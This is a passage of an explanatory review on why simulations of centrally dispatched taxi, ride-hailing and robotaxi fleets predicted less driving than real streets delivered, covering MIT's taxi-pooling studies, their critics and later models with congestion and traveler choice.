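# When simulated benefits of coordinated vehicle fleets do not appear on real streets

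## What coordinated fleets were expected to do, and the terms needed to judge it

A coordinated vehicle fleet is a group of cars that one computer program sends from passenger to passenger, in place of drivers who each look for their own fares. Researchers have studied such fleets mainly in simulation. They take a record of trips that people made in a city, let a program assign those trips to virtual cars, and measure how many cars and how much driving the trips require. In simulations from 2014 onward, far fewer cars could serve the same trips with less driving.

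Two kinds of service have since put parts of the idea on real streets. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft, which many studies call transportation network companies (TNCs), sell rides by app in cars with drivers. Robotaxis are self-driving ride-hailing cars with nobody at the wheel. Most studies of ride-hailing have found more driving and slower traffic, and California's robotaxis run nearly half their miles empty.

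### The 2014 case and the 2023 reversal

The Senseable City Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studies cities through large digital records, helped make the case for shared rides. Santi, Resta and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks*, used a year of New York taxi trips to calculate that passengers who accepted a few minutes' inconvenience could have cut the total length of those trips by 40% or more. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in September 2014. In the same month, Uber was starting trials of UberPool, which matched strangers into one car at a lower price. Carlo Ratti, the lab's director and one of the paper's six authors, presented the result as a practical finding. "Our research shows what would happen if people have sharing as an option," he said in the university's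 announcement, MIT News' *Ride-sharing could cut cabs’ road time by 30 percent*. The lab later studied UberPool with Uber.

Nine years later, Ratti publicly changed his mind. Ratti and Rossant (2023) put "We were wrong" in the subheading of *Uber was supposed to help traffic. It didn't*, an opinion piece for the San Francisco Chronicle. In the body, they are more guarded, calling the research "technically right" but saying it failed to account for how people would behave once car rides became cheap. Riders had come from buses, subways and sidewalks as well as from other cars. Ratti and Rossant cited an estimate that ride-hailing trips produced 69% more carbon dioxide than the trips they displaced, and they expected robotaxis to repeat the mistake on a far greater scale.

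Ratti wrote the piece with John Rossant, who founded and runs CoMotion, a conference and media business concerned with urban transport. Only Ratti had worked on the 2014 study, with Paolo Santi, Giovanni Resta, Michael Szell, Stanislav Sobolevsky and Steven Strogatz. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, mistakenly described it as research on how Uber and Lyft would affect the number of vehicles on the road, but the study used data on taxi trips from 2011.

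Some people did foresee that cheaper shared taxis would change how people travel. Santi and colleagues wrote in their discussion that a cheaper and more efficient taxi system should attract more demand, and that the current number of vehicles "or an even higher number" might serve it. Ratti made the same point that week in *Taxi-Sharing Boosts Energy Efficiency, But Will Riders Get on Board?* (Nunez, 2014): "If prices go down, a new category of people might start taking taxis." Luis Bettencourt, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, warned at the same time that shared taxis could draw passengers off public transit and might even worsen pollution. The reason the forecast failed was therefore public within days of publication, but without an estimate of how many extra riders to expect. The press and the companies repeated the 40%, which had been calculated.

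Optimistic forecasts have continued. Ratti has since written, in a New York Times piece summarized by MIT News, that autonomous driving could let cities run on a small fraction of today's vehicles. In 2026, two universities in the same Texas metropolitan area reached opposite conclusions within three months. Lopez (2026) reported in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* that researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington found self-driving cars may increase both travel and congestion. Wood (2026) reported in *SMU report suggests driverless cars could cut congestion in DFW, concerns remain* that a Southern Methodist University study suggested the cars could reduce congestion around Dallas and Fort Worth.

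### A fleet as a multi-agent system

A multi-agent system consists of several decision-makers whose results depend on what the others do. For example, suppose twenty taxi drivers hear that a concert is ending and all drive to the main gate, where only five cars are needed. Each made a sensible choice, but fifteen have wasted the journey, and a customer across town waits longer. Under central dispatch, one program assigns every vehicle in the fleet to trips, so it can send five cars to the gate and keep the rest where the next requests are likely.

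Central dispatch also has disadvantages. Awad Abdelhalim, who studied California's robotaxi records, told Smith (2026, *Why, Robot*) that robotaxis start from a depot and have to spread across the city before they can serve anyone, whereas human drivers start from their homes and are already scattered.

The larger limit is that a dispatcher controls only one fleet. Under fragmentation, when a market is split among fleets that do not coordinate, the nearest car may belong to the wrong company. "If you allow everyone to optimize independently, it generates extra congestion," Ratti said in *Reducing Urban Congestion through Ride-Hailing*, an article from MIT's urban planning department (DUSP). Private motorists choose their own routes and hours. Travelers decide whether to ride based on the price and the wait, which depend on how many others are riding, and the number of riders also affects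 traffic speed. In a simulation where only the dispatcher makes decisions, everyone else behaves as programmed. This reduces the problem to a very large scheduling puzzle that a computer can solve well, but it leaves out most of the multi-agent system.

### Terms for counting trips and miles

Pooling means that separate parties with different trips share one vehicle for part of the way, as when two strangers from neighboring blocks take one taxi to the airport. A couple riding to dinner together is a single party, so their ride is not pooled.

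Vehicle miles are the total distance that vehicles drive, with or without a passenger. Empty miles, also called deadheading, are those driven without a passenger, either while waiting for a request or on the way to a pickup. A car that drives two miles to a pickup and then five miles with a customer adds seven vehicle miles, two of them empty. Sources report empty driving either as vehicle miles per passenger mile or as a share of all vehicle miles, and the two are easy to confuse. Fortune (2024) reported that ride-hailing cars in major US cities travel up to 1.6 miles for each passenger mile, while Smith put the empty share of robotaxi mileage at roughly 45%. With one passenger per ride, 1.6 vehicle miles per passenger mile means an empty share of 37.5%, and a 45% empty share means about 1.8 vehicle miles per passenger mile.

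Mode substitution occurs when a ride replaces a trip the person would have made another way. In Chengdu, China, a third of ride-hailing trips replaced public transit trips, according to MIT Climate's *Does ride-sharing substitute for or complement public transit?* (2020). An induced trip is one that nobody would have made without the new service, such as a trip to a dinner across town that someone would have skipped if getting there required two buses. Fixed demand is the modeling assumption that the number, time and place of trips stay the same whatever the service offers. A modeler who replays last year's taxi trips through a new dispatch program, and keeps the same trips when the fare falls by a third, has assumed fixed demand.

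These terms matter because the effect of a ride depends on its counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the service. If two people each want to go five miles in roughly the same direction, a pooled car might drive two empty miles to reach them and six more to deliver both, for a total of eight. The table compares that total with the miles that would be driven under several alternatives. It assumes that a solo taxi also drives two empty miles per pickup and that the bus runs with or without them.

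| Without the pooled ride | Vehicle miles without it | Vehicle miles with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes a taxi alone | 14 | 8 |
| Each drives a private car | 10 | 8 |
| One drives, one takes the bus | 5 | 8 |
| One drives, one stays home | 5 | 8 |
| Both take the bus | 0 | 8 |

The pooled ride is the same in all five rows, but it reduces driving in the first two and adds driving in the other three. A study that starts from taxi trip records and holds demand fixed can only produce the result in the first row, the most favorable one, because everyone in the records had already chosen a taxi.

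### Why a little more traffic can mean much more delay

Delay is travel time beyond what the same trip would take on an empty road. If a drive takes ten minutes at dawn and sixteen at rush hour, the rush-hour delay is six minutes. Santi and colleagues instead used the word for the extra minutes a pooled passenger spends compared with riding alone. A dispatcher can keep that extra time under five minutes while traffic delay rises for everyone on the road.

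Traffic engineers often estimate travel time from the amount of traffic with a volume-delay formula. The best-known version, which the US Bureau of Public Roads introduced in the 1960s, is

T = T0(1 + a(V/C)^b)

T is the time a car needs to cover a stretch of road, and T0 is the time when the road is empty. V is the number of vehicles per hour that want to use the stretch, and C is its capacity, the number it can carry per hour. The constants a and b set how sharply traffic slows as V rises. Their usual values are a = 0.15 and b = 4.

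For example, a stretch of road might take ten minutes to drive when empty. When the road is half full, V/C is 0.5. Its fourth power is 0.0625, and multiplying by 0.15 gives a little over 0.009, so the drive takes about 10.1 minutes, a delay of under six seconds. When the road is full, V/C is 1 and the drive takes 11.5 minutes. Doubling the traffic therefore increases the delay sixteenfold, to 90 seconds.

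If each road carries 10% more cars, the delay on the half-full road rises from about six seconds to eight, which no driver would notice, while the delay on the full road rises from 90 seconds to 132. Delay rises by 46% on both roads, because 1.1 to the fourth power is 1.46, but total travel time rises by 0.4% on the first and 6% on the second. Anyone reading a traffic study therefore needs to know whether a percentage refers to delay or to travel time.

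The formula also gives the delay that each car causes other drivers. A car that joins the full road loses 90 seconds itself and slows every other car very slightly. Those small delays add up to about six minutes (the 90 seconds times b), compared with 23 seconds on the half-full road. The person ordering the ride and the company that sends the car bear only the 90 seconds, so a city can end up with more traffic than its residents want even though each of them chose reasonably.

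The result is an approximation for one stretch of road. It leaves out queues that back up through an intersection and block the cross street, so it probably understates delays in a crowded downtown. It does account for a harm specific to taxis and ride-hailing, which is that a car stopping in a traffic lane to let someone out lowers C. If stopping cars take away 10% of the full road's capacity, the delay rises from 90 seconds to 137 with no additional vehicles.

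### Three ways a simulated benefit can fail to appear

Sometimes a prediction is wrong even though the conditions the modeler described held. A dispatch program that achieved five-minute waits in simulation might deliver nine-minute waits with the same cars and the same requests, because the virtual cars crossed town at speeds that real ones never reach. Such errors can be hard to trace. MIT's civil engineering department (MIT CEE) reported that its researchers found that fleet simulations often differ in ways their makers do not fully document, and that small choices about how to represent congestion or generate ride requests can change the results. Two studies that look comparable may therefore rest on quite different assumptions.

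A conditional prediction can also be correct but of no use in a city where its conditions fail. Santi and colleagues calculated what pooling could do if the trips were those of 2011, passengers accepted the extra minutes, and general traffic conditions stayed much the same. They state the last condition as a presumption in the paper's supplement. More riders and slower streets do not refute that calculation. The economist Joe Cortright made the same distinction about a later MIT study, in which ride-hailing could replace 85% of New York's taxis if up to ten passengers shared each vehicle. According to Streetsblog NYC's *No, Giant Shared Ubers Aren’t About to Solve City Traffic Problems* (2017), he called the mathematics sound but faulted the assumptions.

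"Technically right" is a defense of this conditional kind, and it holds up fairly well for the 2014 paper. It works less well for what Ratti said when the paper came out, which was that the research showed what would happen if people had sharing as an option. Uber Pool gave people that option, but the cut in driving did not follow, so his version of the claim was a wrong prediction.

The remaining possibility is that the simulation measured something other than what people cared about, usually fleet size. *Study*, from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), reported that 3,000 four-passenger cars could serve 98% of New York's taxi demand, and suggested on that basis that pooled rides from Uber and Lyft could play a big role in reducing congestion. But 3,000 is the number of cars a company must own, while congestion depends on how many miles cars drive, and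 where and when they drive them. If a company replaces ten cars that each drive 50 miles a day with three that each drive 200, its fleet shrinks by 70% but its total daily mileage rises by 20%, from 500 to 600.

Retellings of the 2014 result switched between measures in this way. The paper's abstract gives a 40% cut in the total length of taxi trips. Scientific American's *How Driverless Cars Will Transform Cities*, the lab's own account for a general audience, described the 40% as a reduction in the number of cars, and Ratti and Rossant described it as a reduction in the taxi fleet. Santi and colleagues did link trip length to fleet size by counting each pair of shared trips as one taxi saved, but they called this a proxy. Both measures also cover only taxis, because the data excluded the private cars, vans and buses that share the road with them and whose speed determines whether a city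 benefits.

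## Simulations that dispatch a fleet to a fixed set of trips

New York's taxis record the time and place of every pickup and drop-off, and in 2011 the city's 13,586 taxis logged 172 million trips. Researchers used records like these in three simulations of how a central dispatcher would have handled the same passengers. They calculated how much driving would be saved if passengers shared in pairs, how small the fleet could be if one car carried several parties at once, and how few taxis would be needed if nobody shared.

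### Matching passengers in pairs

Santi and colleagues kept the roughly 150 million trips that began and ended in Manhattan. They moved each pickup and drop-off to the nearest of 4,091 street intersections and used the taxi records to estimate the driving time between any two intersections at each hour of the day.

Santi and colleagues then drew what they call a shareability network, with one point for each trip. A link joins two trips if a single car could carry both passengers, with their rides overlapping for part of the way, and pick up and drop off each of them no more than a set number of minutes later than a solo taxi would have. With a ten-minute limit, the network of 2011 trips has more than 100 billion links.

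A trip may have links to many others but can share with only one, so the program has to choose which trips to pair. Suppose passengers A, B, C and D all want taxis at about the same time. Pairing A with B would save 1 mile of driving, B with C would save 1.5 miles, and C with D would save 1 mile. No other pair can share within the limit. A dispatcher who starts with the best single pair would match B with C and save 1.5 miles, but A and D would then have no one to share with. Pairing A with B and C with D would save 2 miles.

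In graph theory, a set of links that share no points is called a matching, and the matching with the largest total saving is a maximum weighted matching. Algorithms that find one without trying every combination have existed for decades. For n trips, the computation grows roughly in proportion to n² log n, which is manageable even for a large city.

Santi and colleagues ran the matching with two goals, maximizing the number of shared trips or minimizing total travel time. Both goals lead to the same pairs in the example above. They would conflict if B and C lived on the same block and could save 2.5 miles by sharing. Pairing only B with C would then minimize driving, while the plan with the most sharing would still use two pairs and require an extra half mile of driving.

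A real dispatcher cannot know who will call five minutes from now. Santi and colleagues therefore compared an "Oracle" model, which is given every future trip in advance, with an "Online" model, which can pair only trips that start within a minute of each other. If D in the example calls three minutes after C, the Online model cannot pair them, and the best remaining choice is B with C, for 1.5 miles.

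The difference between the models is largest when passengers will accept only a short delay. With a one-minute limit, the Oracle model could pair 94.5% of trips and the Online model fewer than 30%. With a five-minute limit, both could pair nearly all trips, and total travel time fell by 40% under the Oracle model, which has perfect foresight, and by 32% under the Online model. These savings count only the time taxis spend with a passenger, which Santi and colleagues put at about 75% of their time on duty. Once they allowed for empty driving, the savings fell to 30% and 24%. They call the 40% that the press repeated a theoretical upper bound, and the figure closest to a working service is 24%.

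With a five-minute limit, letting three trips share a car instead of two raised the proportion of vehicle trips saved from about 50% to about 60%. With limits under two and a half minutes, it made almost no difference. Santi and colleagues doubted that the gain would justify the effort. Their method could not finish the calculation for four or more trips.

This model includes trips but no taxis. Santi and colleagues left existing dispatch systems to find a car for each pair of trips, so the result excludes the time passengers spend waiting for an empty car to reach them. They cited T-Share, an earlier simulation of taxis in Beijing that tracked cars and rerouted them as requests came in. It served 25% more passengers while cutting the distance driven by 13%. Beijing and Manhattan differ in many ways, but the 13% saving in a model with cars suggests that much of the 40% may come from leaving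 cars out.

Santi and colleagues also tested pooling with fewer trips to match. They deleted taxis from the records at random and found that nearly every trip could still be paired at 100,000 trips a day, a quarter of the usual number. They inferred that pooling could work even where few passengers are willing to share, but the test is weak support for this. They ran it in the Oracle model, where thin demand matters least. Deleting taxis also removes their trips from the city, whereas passengers who refuse to share still take taxis. If a quarter of passengers agree to share and all of them are matched, a 40% saving on their trips is only a 10% saving overall.

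### Assigning groups of riders to moving cars

Fixed pairs waste seats, because a car could pick up someone new whenever a passenger gets out. Alonso-Mora, Samaranayake and colleagues (2017), in *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment*, built a program that changes routes while cars are moving and handles vehicles with up to ten seats. It repeats these steps as requests come in:

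1. It links two requests if one car could serve both within the limits on waiting and delay. It links a car to a request if the car could reach that passenger in time without making the people already aboard too late.
2. It builds larger groups out of these links. Three requests can ride together only if every two of them can, so the program can discard most combinations without checking them. For each group that survives, it looks for a car and a route that keep everyone within the limits.
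3. It makes a quick first assignment, giving each car at most one group and each request at most one car. It scores an assignment by adding up the passengers' delays, with a large penalty for every request that gets no car.
4. It improves that assignment by integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under constraints.
5. It sends cars that still have nothing to do toward places where requests are going unserved.

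With the four passengers from the earlier example, a quick first assignment might put B with C. Given more time, the program would find that pairing A with B and C with D is better. If time ran out first, the dispatcher would still have a usable plan. Daniela Rus, who led the work at MIT, calls this an "anytime optimal algorithm", meaning that the answer improves the longer the program runs. A passenger who is still waiting can also be moved to a different car if the program finds a better combination. According to Rus, sending idle cars to busy areas speeds up service by 20%.

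Alonso-Mora and colleagues tested the program on about 3 million New York taxi rides, roughly a week's worth. They limited the wait for a car to two, five or seven minutes, and the total delay to twice that. In the best-known result, they report that 3,000 four-seat cars or 2,000 ten-seat vehicles could serve 98% of the demand, with a mean wait of 2.8 minutes and a mean trip delay of 3.5 minutes.

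That sentence gives one pair of averages for two quite different fleets. MIT News' *How ride-sharing can improve traffic, save money, and help the environment* reports an average wait of 2.7 minutes for the four-seat fleet, and 95% of demand served by the ten-seat fleet instead of 98%. The discrepancies are small, but the 2.8-minute average may not apply to the four-seat cars.

To serve 98% of the 400,000 trips on a typical day, each of the 3,000 cars would have to serve about 130, whereas the 13,586 taxis averaged about 30 each. That is more than five pickups an hour around the clock, which leaves little room for refueling, repairs or a driver who is late for a shift. About 8,000 trips a day would still go unserved.

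The scoring does not reward driving less. An assignment that saves a passenger one minute by sending an empty car two extra miles gets a better score. Sharing can still cut mileage, because a small fleet often cannot reach everyone in time without it. Alonso-Mora and colleagues set out to measure the tradeoffs among fleet size, seats, waiting, delay and operating cost, not the effect on traffic.

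### Finding the smallest fleet when nobody shares

Four of the six people behind the 2014 study returned to the taxi records with Moe Vazifeh, this time without having strangers share a car. In *Addressing the minimum fleet problem in on-demand urban mobility*, Vazifeh, Santi and colleagues (2018) object that some earlier studies "require changes in human attitudes towards mobility". They looked instead for the smallest number of cars that could serve every trip, with each car taking one trip at a time, without delaying any passenger.

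Their network again has one point per trip, but each link now has a direction. It runs from one trip to a later one if a car could drop off the first passenger and reach the next pickup on time. Suppose trip A runs from 9:00 to 9:10, B from 9:05 to 9:20, C from 9:15 to 9:30 and D from 9:25 to 9:40. After trip A, a car could reach the start of C or D on time. After trip B, it could reach only D. If the dispatcher sends A's car to D, B's car has no next passenger and C needs another car, so the four trips take three cars. Sending A's car to C and B's car to D covers them with two.

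A chain of linked trips represents one car's working day, so the smallest fleet is the smallest number of chains that covers every trip. Because trips are ordered in time, their network has no loops, and a fast, exact method can find this number. No fast method is known for arbitrary networks.

Vazifeh and colleagues limited how long a car may go without a passenger between two trips. With no limit, a program that minimizes fleet size would send cars across the city or leave them waiting for hours to pick up one more fare. They tried several limits and settled on 15 minutes. Beyond that, the fleet hardly shrank, while the share of time that cars spent empty kept rising. They observe that a limit of zero, with a separate car for every trip, would be best for traffic if cars could appear at the pickup and vanish at the drop-off. The smallest fleet therefore does not drive the least. They call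 the limit "an important design choice" and leave it to companies, traffic authorities and policy makers.

Vazifeh and colleagues calculated that about 6,000 taxis, 40% fewer than were in circulation, would be enough if the whole day's trips were known in advance. To simulate a live service, they collected requests for one minute at a time and matched each batch to available cars all at once. They gave this version 20% more cars than the calculated minimum, which still left the fleet about 30% smaller than the existing one. It reached more than 92% of passengers within six minutes, a much higher share than when the program sent each caller in turn the car that could arrive soonest.

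These figures fit poorly with the 2014 study. If taxis carried passengers for 75% of their time on duty, better dispatching alone could remove at most the other 25%, because it leaves every ride unchanged. A 40% cut implies that no more than 60% of the taxis in circulation had a passenger. Both estimates come from the same laboratory and the same year's records, so either the two papers use different methods to count taxis on duty, or one estimate is wrong. If the share is 60% rather than 75%, the saving from real-time pooling falls from 24% to 19%.

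When the paper appeared, Ratti extended its logic from taxis to all travel, estimating in MIT News' *How many taxis does a city need?* (2018) that about 140,000 vehicles, around half the number at the time, could in theory meet all of Manhattan's demand for mobility. The method can handle any list of trips with a start, an end and a time. But applying it to private cars assumes that their owners would give them up and use the fleet for the same journeys, a much larger change in attitudes than sharing a taxi.

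### What the three studies hold fixed

| | Santi and colleagues | Alonso-Mora and colleagues | Vazifeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | Manhattan taxi trips of 2011 | About 3 million recorded taxi rides | Manhattan taxi trips of 2011 |
| Road speeds | Estimated from taxi records; the fleet has no effect on them | Same | Same |
| Riders | Everyone accepts any match within the delay limit | Same, with up to ten people aboard | Nobody shares |
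| Operators | One | One | One, with a side test of two and three |
| Vehicles | No cars in the model | Always go where the program sends them | Always go where the program sends them |

Vazifeh and colleagues used data from 2011 taxis to estimate road speeds of about 5.5 meters per second (12 miles per hour) in the busy part of the day and up to 8.5 (19 miles per hour) around midnight. Each of the three models holds traffic constant, so a simulated fleet would travel at the same speed whether it doubled or halved its mileage, and none of the studies could have shown traffic getting better or worse.

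Santi and colleagues cite surveys in which people gave the extra time and the loss of privacy as their main reasons for not carpooling, and they ask for future work on the "psychological limitations of taxi sharing". They also saw "ample hope" that new sharing services would overcome such obstacles. Strogatz, the mathematician among them, was blunter about passengers' wish for privacy and the likely resistance of taxi drivers facing layoffs. "These are tricky problems to think about," he said in an item from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), "and they're not math problems, exactly." The study also assumed one passenger per trip, which probably had little effect on the results. The average was 1.3, so two parties would usually fit in one taxi.

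Vazifeh and colleagues were the most explicit about drivers and companies. They warn that shifts, maximum working hours and driver availability, which they left for later work, could push the required fleet above their estimate. They also call a market with a single operator "highly undesirable" for passengers because it would reduce competition and raise prices. When they divided the trips at random between two equal companies, the total fleet had to grow by 4% to 6%, and with three companies by 6% to 10%. These increases are small, but the test gives each company an equal share of passengers and leaves out competition for them, which later simulations with rival fleets include.

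### Cortright's objections, and what the researchers could answer

The 2017 study attracted the sharpest criticism of the three. Joe Cortright's *Pollyanna's ride-sharing breakthrough* (2017), published by City Observatory within days, mainly criticized the researchers for treating demand as fixed. Taxis provided about 360,000 rides a day in Manhattan, while public transit carried about 2.8 million trips to or from the borough. If a shared car became nearly as cheap as the subway, some transit passengers would switch and could "swamp" the savings. New York also limits the number of taxis by law, so the records leave out people who wanted a taxi but couldn't find one.

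Cortright did not say how many passengers would have to switch, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Santi and colleagues calculated a 24% saving for real-time pooling with empty driving included. A 32% increase in ridership would cancel that saving, because 1.32 times 0.76 is almost exactly 1. On 360,000 rides, that is about 115,000 more, or 4% of the transit trips. Fuller cars would raise this threshold, and so would the extra riders, by making matches easier to find. Longer trips would lower it, and trips into Manhattan from other boroughs are often longer than taxi rides within Manhattan. Even if the threshold were twice as high, the saving would disappear if one transit passenger in twelve switched.

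Cortright also objected to treating a study as authoritative because its dataset is large. The taxi records describe choices people made at 2011 or 2013 prices with the alternatives they had then, and they leave out almost everyone who went by train, bus, bicycle or on foot. To show how little a fleet calculation proves about behavior, he proposed an absurd scenario whose arithmetic might well hold but which nobody would take as a forecast. If Manhattan banned private cars and taxis and ran five times as many buses, perhaps 1,000 forty-seat buses could do the work of the 2,000 vans.

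He also doubted that taxi passengers would share. People who take taxis in Manhattan could often get there faster by subway, so they are paying for privacy, comfort, certainty and perhaps status. An expensive restaurant could serve many more diners as a cafeteria, he wrote, but it would lose the customers who came for the service. He noted that some passengers do much worse than the mean wait of 2.8 minutes and mean delay of 3.5 minutes. MIT News cited Lyft's own figure that half of its San Francisco trips in 2015 were carpools, but that figure covers only one city.

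Some of this criticism applies to the paper's publicity rather than to the paper itself. MIT CSAIL wrote that carpooling apps could cut the number of "taxis on the road" by 75%, which is a fair account of the result. MIT News wrote "vehicles on the road" and promised a threefold cut in congestion in its subheading, and several newspapers and broadcasters repeated the claim about cars in general. Cortright noticed the change from taxis to vehicles. He also made errors, such as attributing 3,000 ten-passenger vehicles to the study, but his argument does not depend on them.

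The simulation does not support the claims about congestion and pollution, because it cannot predict how many more passengers cheap rides would attract or how slowly cars would move once those passengers were added. The researchers could reasonably defend using a fixed set of trips, since they had built a dispatcher, which needs a list of requests. Anyone who thinks cheap rides would attract 115,000 more passengers can add them to the file and run the program again. The researchers could also argue that taxi records were the best available evidence of where and when people in Manhattan want to be driven.

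Vazifeh and colleagues conceded this the following year, without mentioning Cortright. They wrote that more efficient transport sometimes increases demand, which could reduce the benefit to traffic. Measuring the effect, they said, would require combining their dispatch method with a detailed traffic simulation and a model of how individual passengers choose. They called this "a challenging task" and left it to future work.

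## Simulations in which travellers, traffic and rival fleets respond

Researchers elsewhere had already begun to relax these fixed assumptions, and some of them forecast more driving as early as 2014.

### Counting the empty miles

Fagnant and Kockelman (2014), in *The Travel and Environmental Implications of Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a fleet of robotaxis in an imaginary city based loosely on Austin, Texas. The city is a ten-mile by ten-mile square, and the fleet serves about 3.5% of residents' car trips, or 60,551 trips a day. Every five minutes the program assigns waiting travelers to the nearest free cars, then moves some idle cars toward areas where it predicts a shortage. Travelers don't share rides, and cars can park anywhere for any length of time.

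A fleet of 1,688 cars met this demand with an average wait of under 20 seconds. Fagnant and Kockelman estimated that each car could replace nearly 12 private cars, or 8 or 9 if people used cars as intensively as they do in Seattle. Total driving rose by 10.7% because the fleet drove 32,060 empty miles a day. Empty miles made up 9.6% of the fleet's mileage, about a fifth of the share for California's robotaxis.

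The model could not have produced a decrease in vehicle miles. Nobody in it shares a ride or changes a trip, so carrying passengers takes exactly as many miles as it did in their own cars, and every empty mile is extra. The one possible offset is the driving people do to find parking, which Fagnant and Kockelman mention but leave out. They still forecast a 5.6% cut in greenhouse gases because they assume sedans would replace a mix of vehicles that included pickup trucks and SUVs.

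Luis Martínez simulated a weekday's trips within Lisbon for the International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015). The Forum is an intergovernmental policy body, and Michelin and Nissan took part in the project. Martínez reconstructed the trips from a travel survey, and the simulated fleet had to deliver all of them at the same times while replacing every bus. Travelers walk if the trip is under a kilometer, take the underground if it runs conveniently between the two ends, and otherwise use the fleet. The pooled service uses cars with up to eight seats, and the solo service carries one traveler per car at a time.

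The Forum simulated each service with and without the underground. It also modeled a transition in which the fleet takes half of the trips not made on foot or by underground, and private cars take the rest. The table compares each case with Lisbon at the time.

| Fleet's share of remaining trips | Service | Underground | Cars, as % of today's | Driving, weekday | Driving, morning peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
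| All | Pooled | Yes | 10% | +6% | +9% |
| All | Pooled | No | 13% | +22% | +25% |
| All | Solo | Yes | 17% | +44% | +55% |
| All | Solo | No | 23% | +89% | +103% |
| Half | Pooled | Yes | 78% | +30% | +36% |
| Half | Pooled | No | 102% | +60% | +68% |
| Half | Solo | Yes | 82% | +51% | +56% |
| Half | Solo | No | 107% | +91% | +97% |

Driving rises in all eight cases, even where nine out of ten cars are removed. A shared car covers nearly 200 kilometers a day, compared with 30 for a private one. The Forum attributed about 30% of the fleet's final mileage to former bus riders when rides were pooled, and nearly half when passengers rode alone. The rest of the increase came from cars repositioning while empty and making detours to collect other passengers. The Forum considered a 9% rise at rush hour manageable, but not a doubling.

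Two modeling choices make the increases larger. First, the totals cover car travel, but the fleet also replaces the buses, which account for 13% of vehicle mileage in Lisbon. If today's total excludes buses, as its label suggests, including them would turn the 6% increase into a fall of about 7%, though the other seven cases would still show an increase. Second, the transition cases remove every bus while half the remaining trips go by private car, so many former bus passengers start driving. A city that kept its buses during the transition would probably see a smaller increase.

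Larger shared vehicles can reverse the result. According to the trade publication TransportXtra, a follow-up study by the Forum combined shared taxis with small on-demand buses and found that miles driven fell, emissions dropped to 71.9% of Lisbon's current level, and average occupancy rose from 1.2 to 2.3 people per vehicle. The forecast therefore depends on Lisbon's drivers being willing to ride in vehicles much like minibuses.

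The Forum's summary and the trade press emphasized the finding about fleet size over the finding about driving. The summary began with the figure of 10% of cars and put the increase in travel second. The Dutch trade site Infrasite ran the story as *Self-driving shared vehicles could take 9 out of 10 cars*, and ITS International published much the same text. Both articles mention the projected increase in total kilometers only after the figures on fleet size and parking, and a reader who stopped at the headline would have expected emptier roads.

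### When the fleet changes the speed of traffic

Fagnant and Kockelman set their simulated cars' speed at 33 miles per hour, or 21 at rush hour, regardless of how many cars were on the road. Three years later, Levin, Li and colleagues, including Kockelman, warned in *A general framework for modeling shared autonomous vehicles* (2017) that studies with unrealistic congestion, including hers, might have "greatly exaggerated" the benefits.

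One study simulated a fleet in downtown Austin traffic during the two-hour morning peak, when people make 62,836 trips. The simulator divides each street into short cells and moves the traffic forward every six seconds. A full cell holds up the cars behind it, so a queue at one intersection can spread back into the streets that feed it.

Without pooling, the fleet needed at least 17,500 cars to serve everyone within six hours, or one car for every 3.6 travelers, compared with one for every 9.3 in an earlier simulation. Most morning commuters go downtown, so cars often had to drive back out empty after dropping someone off, and these return trips slowed everyone. Levin and colleagues tried fleets of up to 60,000 cars, but the average time spent in the car never fell below 9.8 minutes.

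With pooling, trips in a fleet of 2,000 four-seat cars took an average of 6.5 minutes, including the wait. With 11,000 cars, the time in the car, without the wait, averaged 17.5 minutes. A free car was usually available at once, so people who might have shared rode alone, and the extra car trips congested the streets.

Levin and colleagues calculated that the same trips take 15.2 minutes in today's private cars and 6.5 minutes in the pooled fleet. The fleet uses intersections without traffic signals, where each self-driving car reserves a slot to cross. Private self-driving cars using the same intersections take 4.1 minutes. The new intersections therefore account for the whole improvement, and the pooled fleet is 57% slower than private cars at the same intersections. Part of that gap may come from the fleet's simpler method of choosing routes.

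Beojone and Geroliminis (2020), in *On the inefficiency of ride-sourcing services towards urban congestion*, modeled traffic in a much simpler way. They treated the center of Shenzhen, in southern China, as one pool of traffic in which speed depends only on how many vehicles are moving. Up to 36,000 vehicles, their formula is

v = 36e^(−0.0483m)

where v is the speed in kilometers per hour and m is the number of moving vehicles in thousands. With 20,000 vehicles moving, traffic travels at 13.7 kilometers per hour. If 3,000 more cars join, the speed drops to 11.8 for everyone. An empty car slows traffic as much as a full one, and a parked car does not count.

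The simulation covered three hours with a rush hour in the middle, using fleets of 1,000 to 7,000 cars. Idle cars cruise at random near their last drop-off. As the fleet grows, passengers wait less but all traffic slows, so the average journey is shortest at an intermediate fleet size. The shortest average was 15.6 minutes, with 2,500 cars and 90% of passengers willing to share.

A company that earns money from each ride has a reason to run more cars than that. At constant fares, revenue peaked with 5,500 cars and no sharing, and journeys then took 37% longer than in the best case. Game theorists call the ratio of these journey times the price of anarchy, a measure of how much worse the outcome is when each party pursues its own interest. When idle cars waited in parking lots, the gap shrank to 7% at most, but this requires a parking space for every car in the fleet.

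Part of the 37% gap depends on whether passengers will share rides, which the company does not control. When only 30% of them were willing and the fleet was the right size for that level of sharing, journeys took 13% longer than in the best case. About a third of the gap would therefore remain even if the company chose its fleet size for the city's benefit.

Passengers' willingness to share rides did little to reduce driving. With 3,000 cars on the road, raising the proportion of willing passengers from zero to 90% increased cruising time from 4,860 to 5,584 vehicle-hours, because each shared ride freed a car that kept circulating. The service cut total driving only when the fleet was small, most passengers would share and idle cars parked. Santi and colleagues' model of taxi pooling could not show this effect because it did not include cars.

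### When travelers choose

All of these models still fix the number of people who want to travel. To let travelers choose, modelers usually give each option a cost that combines the fare with the time it takes, then calculate how likely a person is to pick it. In the common logit formula, the probability of choosing a car ride over a bus is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(R − B)))

R is the full cost of the ride, B is the full cost of the bus, and k sets how strongly people react to a difference between them.

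Suppose the ride costs $12 in fare and time, the bus costs $10, and k is 0.3 per dollar. About 35% of people take the ride. If the fare falls by $4, the share rises to 65%. The extra cars then slow traffic, which adds $1 to the cost of the ride, while the bus has its own lane and keeps its speed. The share falls to 57%. Fewer riders mean slightly faster streets, so the program repeats the calculation until the share stops changing. A model with fixed demand would have kept the share at 35%, and one with choice but no congestion would have predicted 65%.

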